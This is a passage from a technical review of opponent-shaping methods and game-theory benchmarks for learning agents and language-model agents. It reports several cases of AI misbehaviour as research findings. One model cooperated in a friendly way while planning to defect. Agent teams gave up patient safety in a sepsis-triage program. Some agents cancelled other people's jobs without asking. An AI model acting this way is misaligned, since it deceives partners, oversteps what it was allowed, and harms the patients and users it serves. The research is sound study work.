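| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 |
| Naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

This happens because positions on the grid reveal past moves. For example, if both players are on the same square as a coin, they have probably both just gone for it, so one of them was taking a coin of the other's colour. An agent can therefore punish defection without remembering it.

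Another weakness of the Coin Game is that a skilled agent can collect every coin before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner never learns. The skilled agent scores well without having shaped its opponent. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new naive learner can still learn against a fully trained agent.

The Coin Game scores also show why both payoffs matter. M-FOS with evolutionary training earned less than Shaper, but M-FOS and its partner earned 5.40 in total, compared with 1.28 for Shaper and its partner.

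### When cooperation takes more than one move

The last column of the table comes from "Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix", a harder game in which players walk around a grid and see only part of their surroundings. They collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then fire a beam to interact with each other. A player holding one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with 25 per cent probability. Cooperation therefore requires a series of choices about where to go and what to collect.

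Every shaping method in the table raised both players' payoffs above those of two naive learners, so this benefit carried over from the matrix game. But Shaper achieved it with a strategy that a two-by-two matrix game doesn't allow. Early in a trial, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, which left its partner mostly cooperate coins to learn with.

The agents' success also depended on their partner. Two Shapers earned about 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents about 16.3. When Shaper was paired with M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1, close to the level of two naive learners.

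*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, by Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), compares a matrix game with its spatial version more directly. They put the Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid with two hunters, a stag and two plants. Hunters who reach the stag together get 25 each, a hunter who reaches it alone gets −1, and a plant is worth 2. They made eight versions by varying whether the hunters' starting places were fixed or random, whether the stag's starting place was fixed or random, and whether the stag approached the nearest hunter or moved at random.

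As a matrix game, this is an easy Stag Hunt. Greed is 2 − 25 = −23 and fear is 2 − (−1) = 3, so *p*\* is 3/26, or about 12 per cent. Naive learners with random starting probabilities would learn to play stag about 97 per cent of the time.

On the grid, independent PPO learners mostly hunted stag in five of the eight versions. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they almost always gathered plants.

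The payoffs on the grid do not explain this. Yasir and colleagues measured them by pairing trained hunters with trained gatherers. When everything was random, two hunters averaged about 8.4 each, a lone hunter 0.4 and a gatherer nearly 2. These payoffs still make the game a Stag Hunt, with *p*\* at about 19 per cent, so naive learners in the matrix game would reach stag in about 93 per cent of runs.

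The agents learned to hunt when the researchers first removed the reward for plants, and they kept hunting after it was restored, so hunting was not too difficult to learn either. Without this preparation, longer training and different settings did not help.

The difference probably comes from how agents behave at the start of learning. An untrained agent that picks a move at random in the matrix game hunts stag half the time. On the grid, two untrained agents moving at random rarely reach a wandering stag together, so at first they behave like matrix-game players with a very low probability of hunting stag. A payoff table doesn't include this starting behavior, even if the payoffs are measured from play on the grid.

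Meulemans and colleagues used CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster when the river is clean. Players can clean the river, harvest apples or "zap" the other player, freezing them for a while. The pattern from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma appeared again. COALA-PG agents got naive agents to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with other methods. The naive agents learned too slowly to start from scratch, so they needed separate preparation.

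### Replacing gradients with payoffs

Advantage Alignment also avoids simulating the other player's updates. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average result from the same situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage *A*¹ at step *t* with

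$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where *A*² is player 2's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. If earlier steps went well for player 1, the sum is positive and player 1 favours actions that help player 2. If they went badly, player 1 favours actions that hurt player 2. This is close to tit-for-tat, and in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma the agents did learn a strategy close to it.

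The extra term in Advantage Alignment depends on earlier steps, so it vanishes in a single-decision game such as Tandem, and the agent becomes a naive learner. It would stop at the equilibrium line, but this would not be evidence that it shapes its opponent well.

The method does not need the other player's parameters, but it needs that player's rewards to estimate *A*². This affected how Duque and colleagues tested it. In the original Negotiation Game, two agents exchange offers over several rounds, and each knows only how much it values the items itself. They made the values public, because otherwise Advantage Alignment would have had an unfair advantage over PPO. They also replaced the rounds with a single simultaneous bid and removed the risk of ending with no deal. For an item worth *v* to an agent that bids *p* while the other bids *q*, the agent receives

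$$\frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\;p+q)}, \qquad 0 \le p, q \le 5.$$

Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Each agent averages 1.5 per item if both bid 5 for everything, and 2.5 if each bids 5 only for the items it values more and nothing for the rest. But an agent earns more by bidding higher, whatever the other does, so the changes turned a bargaining game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. PPO agents bid high for everything, while Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate with each other and were not exploited by an agent that always bid high.

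### More than two players

Advantage Alignment has also worked in a larger group. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest, a game from Melting Pot, an independent collection of test environments. Seven players gather apples, which stop growing back in an area if the players strip it bare. Each player sees an image of only a small part of the scene. The test placed five copies of the Advantage Alignment agent with two players that exploit the others. The agent scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, against 0.94 for PPO and 0.39 for PPO agents that maximised the group's total reward.

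These scores come from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so a typical run may do worse.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested Shaper and LOLA with three, four and five players in four games. A single Shaper usually raised the group's total payoff, but the improvement over naive learning shrank as the group grew. Adding more Shapers helped in Snowdrift, where only one person needs to clear the road. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the total was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, and it fell when they became the majority because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

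Adding players can also change the game itself. In the three-player Stag Hunt of Souly and colleagues, a hunt succeeds if at least two players join. With *k* hunters, everyone then receives 2*k*, and each hunter loses 3. If all three hunt, each gets 3, but a player who stays home while the other two hunt gets 4. Hunting by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium, although it is in the two-player game. A successful hunt is stable only when two players hunt and get 1 each, while the third free-rides and gets 4. The players' main problem is who will do the work, so the game is closer to Chicken than to the two-player Stag Hunt.

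*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 learners that each met a random partner at every step. The Stag Hunt results matched those for two players, with naive learners settling on hare and LOLA learners on stag.

In Hawk-Dove, a relative of Chicken, self-play and population play gave different results. A LOLA learner playing against itself chose the aggressive move about 70 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium. In the population, most LOLA learners specialised in one move, and their average behaviour matched the mixed equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute this to the random matching and expect fixed pairs to behave differently. The payoffs were still known and players still made one decision per meeting, so only the number of players had changed.

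### Can a toy game settle an argument?

Small games are useful partly because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, however small the game. For example, LOLA's failure in Tandem disproves the claim that LOLA learners always reach stable fixed points. The same applies to claims about benchmarks, so one memoryless agent with a high score in the Coin Game disproves the claim that the game requires memory.

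A counterexample does not show how often the failure will occur elsewhere. For example, LOLA was too aggressive in Hawk-Dove with two players, but this did not appear in the population's average behaviour.

Defenders also argue that small games make it easier to find the cause of a result. The LOLA experiment with 20 simulated steps supports this, since Meulemans and colleagues restored cooperation by adding back the naive gradient. But a test can be too simple to include the cause. The flaw in the M-FOS rule appeared only when agents learned from batches of sampled games. Finding it required dropping one assumption but did not require an environment larger than the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

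Small games can also produce strategies that nobody programmed. M-FOS, for example, learned a form of extortion that mathematicians first described in 2012. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes M-FOS and LOLA in a collection of surprising results from AI systems, most of which are much larger.

Critics reply that success in a small game predicts little about success in a larger one. The tournaments of Lee and colleagues offer a way to check. Five methods played in the Coin Game and in three matrix games. One of them, Reciprocator, shapes the other player through rewards tied to that player's payoffs. The table ranks the methods by average payoff against the others:

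| Game | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Shaper, M-FOS, DUOS, naive, Reciprocator |
| Stag Hunt | M-FOS, Shaper, DUOS, naive, Reciprocator |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | DUOS, Shaper, M-FOS, Reciprocator, naive |
| Chicken | Reciprocator, naive, DUOS, Shaper, M-FOS |

The Stag Hunt ranking is almost the same as the Coin Game ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 means identical order). The correlation is only 0.6 for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Coin Game is supposed to extend, and −0.9 for Chicken, where the order is almost reversed. Five methods are too few to show which small game best predicts the Coin Game ranking, and the opponents differed somewhat between tournaments, but a ranking from one game clearly cannot replace a ranking from another.

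DUOS also lost its main ability, shaping its opponents, when it moved from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to the Coin Game. The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to make a separate adjustment for each, so Lee and colleagues let it only shrink or reverse ordinary learning steps. The rule learned to leave those steps almost unchanged, so the agent became an ordinary learner.

Broad patterns have carried over better than rankings. Agents that exploited naive learners and cooperated with each other in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma did much the same in CleanUp-lite. However, the researchers who reported this had developed the training method and adapted the larger game themselves.

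One complaint is that researchers build games to suit their methods. The altered Negotiation Game is one example. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) is another. It applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, an existing simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. In its original form, InvestESG was hardly a social dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental and social scores barely changed the outcome.

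The team therefore made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective. In InvestESG's original calibration, limiting warming to 1.5°C took $2.3 trillion a year. After the change, it takes about $33 billion. Advantage Alignment then produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared.

The change is reasonable for testing whether the method can resolve a dilemma, since the original simulation had almost none. Duque and colleagues explain it openly and derive the conditions under which a simplified version becomes a dilemma. But it weakens any conclusion about real investment policy, because the dilemma the agents solved exists only at a setting far from the designers' estimate.

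Commons Harvest is better evidence for Advantage Alignment, because other researchers designed it and the team did not have to change it to create a dilemma. The result lacks independent confirmation, however. Advantage Alignment was one of two methods that Lee and colleagues left out of their tournaments after it failed their reproduction checks.

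## Using the same games on language-model agents

A language model is already trained when it starts a game. It reads a description of the game and replies with a move, and its training text may have included the same game and its textbook answer. The result of one round may appear in the prompt for the next, but the model's parameters usually stay fixed. LOLA's shaping term has no effect against a player with fixed parameters, because there is no learning step to influence.

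Researchers can therefore use the same payoff table for two tests. They can prompt a finished model and record its choices, which shows the habits it acquired in training. Or they can keep training the model while it plays, which shows how it responds to another learner. If a finished model refuses an unfair offer, it acquired that habit before the game, whereas a model that starts refusing during training may have learned that refusing leads to higher reward.

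### Language models that learn while they play

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts model-free opponent shaping to language models, and tests it on agents that learn. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and both train with PPO. Each player must answer with a single letter, such as C or D, and receives a penalty for anything else.

A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive opponent receives only the previous round's moves and updates its parameters after every episode. The shaper also receives information on how often each outcome has occurred so far in the trial. Like M-FOS, it is trained to maximize total payoff over all the episodes, and it updates only when the trial ends.

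After training, each pair played 100 test games. The table gives average payoffs per round:

| Game | Payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper, then naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3; 0, 4; 4, 0; 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | 1, −1; −1, 1; −1, 1; 1, −1 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2, 2; 1, 3; 3, 1; −5, −5 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
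| Stag Hunt | 4, 4; 0, 3; 3, 0; 1, 1 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma | 6, 3; 0, 4; 4, 0; 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and the difference is then 4. An average difference of 3.86 means the shaper defected against a cooperating opponent in at least 96 per cent of rounds. The opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always defecting, so this pair is far from an equilibrium. The scores reflect the point where training stopped, and an opponent that kept learning would have good reason to change its strategy.

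In Chicken, every pair of naive learners settled on one driver swerving, for a payoff of 1, and the other going straight, for a payoff of 3. The shaper got the higher payoff almost every time.

In the last two games, shaping helps both players. The cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma raises the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6, so the shaper has no reason to exploit a cooperator. The opponent still has an incentive to defect, but the shaper taught it to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten baseline runs settled on hare, while runs with a shaper settled on stag.

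That baseline is lower than we would expect from the payoffs alone. Greed is −1 and fear is 1, so *p*\* is 1/2, and simple naive learners with uniformly drawn starting points would reach stag half the time. The language model probably reached it less often because it started out more likely to choose hare than stag.

Such starting preferences can depend solely on which letters stand for the moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the untrained model's probability of cooperating in the first round was 68 per cent when the moves were N and Y, and 12 per cent when they were I and X. The researchers picked these letters to get a wide range of opponents, and the shaper exploited all of those opponents.

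The result of a control experiment also depended on the letters used for the moves. To check whether the extra information alone explained the shaper's success, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes. In Chicken, this player averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. But when the opponent's moves were relabelled N and M, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the opponent got 3.00. A shaper still got 2.99 against an opponent with those letters.

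ShapeLLM is good evidence that one language model can steer another's training through play alone. But the experiments use only one small model, and the shaper always faces a naive learner. Pairs of LOLA learners crashed in Chicken under some settings, and these results don't rule out the same outcome for two ShapeLLM agents.

### Recording more than the final choice

Most tests of language models use models that are already trained. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 of them and 50 people on 24 games. The easiest are one-round games such as the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Harder ones add repetition, larger groups, and finally hidden information, as in poker and the party game Werewolf. Each pairing played 50 times without messages and 50 times with them.

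In the benchmark's Ultimatum Game, the proposer divides 10 points in whole numbers. The benchmark logs the offer, any refusal, a short explanation of each move, and any messages between the players. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the explanations for qualities such as self-interest and planning, and sorts the messages into 15 types, such as promises and threats.

The models scored between 82 and 95 out of 100 for their behaviour in the Ultimatum Game, and people scored 93. These scores combine several measures, so it is impossible to tell from a 95 whether a model offered 5 points or 3. The extra records are more informative. In games with hidden information, GPT-5 pro scored 92 for reasoning but only 67 for communication, a weakness that would not have been visible in its payoffs.

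In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. The self-interest score of its explanations had already risen from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six, and reached 94 in the tenth. Its messages stayed friendly but committed it to less and less.

Xie and colleagues interpret this as opportunism hidden behind cooperation, but the payoffs are a simpler explanation. Both players knew when the game would end, and defecting in a known last round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The model's cooperation was conditional, but it is unclear from the records whether it would betray a partner in a game with no fixed end. Xie and colleagues also caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

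### Language models as proposers and responders

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier studies of the Ultimatum Game, which found that models, like people, tend to refuse low offers unless the prompt tells them to maximise their payoff, though this varies with the model and the prompt. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that offers also differed widely between models. Twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, divided 100 points. On average, seven offered between 47 and 51, three offered between 20 and 22, one offered 60, and one offered 40, which matched the human average.

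When a model plays against itself, its refusal rate depends on how generous it is as a proposer. A model that always offers half may never have to respond to a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. Qwen3-8B accepted them all. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-9B refused nearly all of them, although they gave up points each time. Gemma2-9B also offered only 22 points on average, so two copies of it would rarely make a deal.

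Larger models give different results. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives who each wanted the best payoff for their own group. One of them proposed a plan, and any of the three could veto it. In 83 of the 120 proposals, some group would have lost points, and that group's representative always voted against the plan. The other 37 proposals helped everyone, and all of them passed.

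The responders therefore judged every offer correctly, and the failures came from the proposer. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have succeeded half the time, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 cases. When the prompt listed how many groups gained under each plan, it did so in 31, about as often as a random choice would.

A frontier model can also concede too easily. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), GPT-6 Astra showed the other side that a different division of supplies would raise their combined score from 40 to 42. The other side threatened to walk away, which would have left each side with 5 points, and Astra accepted the 40-point deal in all three runs. Nemotron 3 Ultra made arithmetic mistakes but held its position.

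The benchmark describes Astra as giving in, but by backward induction accepting is correct if the threat is real, because 40 points are better than 10. There is reason to doubt the threat, since carrying it out would also have hurt the other side, just as refusing an 8–2 split hurts the responder. Whether Astra's choice is sensible or exploitable depends on whether it will meet the same partner again.

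### Is the model responding to the payoffs?

A model can give the right answer because it worked it out or because it remembers it. Some prompts make remembering easy. The responder's prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) opens with the name of the Ultimatum Game and describes it as an economic experiment. Four checks help to separate memory from calculation:

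| Check | What the researcher changes | What a player guided by payoffs should do |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed actions | The names or order of the moves | Make the same choice |
| Reworded story | The setting and the players' descriptions | Make the same choice |
| Altered payoffs | Which choice pays best | Change its choice |
| Unfamiliar game | The whole game, so that there is no known answer | Still find a good choice |

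A model that ignores the payoffs can still pass tests that only rename or reword the game. Qwen3-8B, for example, would accept every offer whatever names were used. Bin Tareaf revealed this by changing the payoffs so that the responder received 40 points for refusing. A responder should then refuse any offer below 40, but Qwen3-8B still accepted 10.

R1-Distill, the only one of the 12 models trained to reason step by step, was also the only one to set its threshold correctly. It refused nearly all offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10 when it should have raised it. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. People treat low offers in much the same way in the ordinary game, but doing so loses points in this one.

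Changing one number allows the same check in the two-choice Ultimatum Game. Suppose the responder receives 3 for refusing the 8–2 split. Refusing now gives it more than the 2 it would get by accepting, so backward induction leads to the fair offer. A model that has memorised the rule that responders should accept any positive amount will still accept the 8–2 split.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of rewording in seven games, including the Ultimatum Game. They kept the payoffs the same and changed only the framing and style. Their method has three steps:

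1. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's choices from the payoffs alone, using some of the wordings.
2. Fit the same kind of model to choices made under a wording left out of the first step.
3. Compare how well the two describe choices under that wording.

If only payoffs mattered, the two fitted models would agree apart from sampling noise. Dong and colleagues measure the disagreement by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and limits how much any score between 0 and 1 could differ between the two models. They found substantial gaps, so behaviour under one wording was often a poor predictor of behaviour under another. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent than the others.

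An agent can reasonably behave differently when the story around a game changes, because a story can change what seems fair without changing the payoffs, as auctioning the roles did in the human experiments. Changing the order of the moves gives the agent no such reason, yet in Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping that order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

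Across all 12 models, changes to presentation alone had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as giving the agent a selfish personality, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Most changes to presentation are therefore harmless, but a researcher cannot know in advance which ones will affect the results.

Rewording the rules of a game can also change how stronger models play. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Claude Sonnet 5 did this with the original wording, but when the rules were restated as a menu, its bids missed the item's value by 8.7 on average. The change had no effect on GPT-5.

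### Does an obscure game help?

The Eagle Game's moves are called Cooperate and Defect, which may lead a language model to treat it as the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though almost nobody has written about the Eagle Game itself. Two models that follow a remembered rule to "always defect" would reach Defect/Defect, the same outcome that two egalitarian players choose. Two models with a habit of cooperating would reach Cooperate/Cooperate and appear to give less weight to the worse-off player.

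Neutral names remove that cue, but two copies of a model may still share a preference for one name, or for whichever move is listed first, and coordinate without considering the payoffs. Bin Tareaf saw this in a game where agents had to agree on a name. Agents appeared to form conventions without negotiating, but when each agent saw the list of names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long in seven of eight models.

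In the Eagle Game, each player should therefore get its own names for the moves, in its own random order. If both players pick the first move on their list, their choices will be random, and each will average 0. Any coordination above that level has to come from the payoffs.

The best way to check whether a model is repeating a remembered answer is to add 2 to the column player's payoffs, which changes an egalitarian leader's choice but not a greedy one's. A remembered answer would stay the same, so a switch is good evidence that the model compared the two players' payoffs.

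Drawing new payoffs while keeping a game's structure helps more than choosing an obscure game, because the new payoffs cannot have appeared in training. The Eagle Game is already public, and later models may have been trained on text about it.

### Failures in realistic work

Tests on realistic work use no payoff table. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent did the work, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 per patient in the test data, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

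Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

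Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84 per cent of it.

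This adjustment alone cannot prove the cause, and the model that read the transcripts had been given each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The interventions provide stronger evidence. On the sepsis task, teams returned to single-agent levels when one coder had authority over the safety of the whole system and everyone shared a written safety specification. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help.

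In that study, all the agents had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, teams of these agents did worse than a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. With the shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

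The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In group bookings, a user's request nearly always went to the agent that finalised the order, but that agent could see it only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

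A two-player payoff table could have shown only some of these failures:

| Failure | Would a two-player table show it? |
|---|---|
| Agents cancel each other's jobs | Yes, as a move that helps one player at the other's expense |
| Nobody takes charge of a shared task | Partly, but not how the problem changes with group size |
| Nobody tests the complete program | No, because the players already know every outcome |
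| An agent acts before reading a message | No, because the table has no messages or timing |

Even the first row needs careful reading, because Paliskara and colleagues found that episodes with cancelled jobs usually had a higher total value than other episodes of the same scenario. Cancelling jobs was therefore unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lowers the total.

The second row resembles the Volunteer's Dilemma, which M3-Bench includes in a five-player version. Everyone gets 8 if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer pays 3. In a single round, if all *N* players are equally likely to volunteer, they are at equilibrium when the chance *r* that a player holds back satisfies

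$$r^{N-1} = \frac38.$$

With two players, each volunteers 62.5 per cent of the time, and nobody volunteers in 14 per cent of games. With five players, these figures are 22 and 29 per cent, and with sixteen they are 6 and 35 per cent. The two-player version is a form of Chicken in which players are already tempted to hold back, but it doesn't show how much worse the problem gets in larger groups. Results from pairs can mislead in other games too. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) found that Prisoner's Dilemma results for pairs of language models did not predict cooperation in networks of 50.

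The Volunteer's Dilemma still does not explain the sepsis teams, because their agents had nothing to gain by leaving a fault for someone else. In a payoff table for these teams, the players' payoffs would be equal within each cell, and a player choosing by payoff would fix the fault. The agents left faults unfixed because each stayed within its assigned part of the program, and a payoff table does not represent such assignments.
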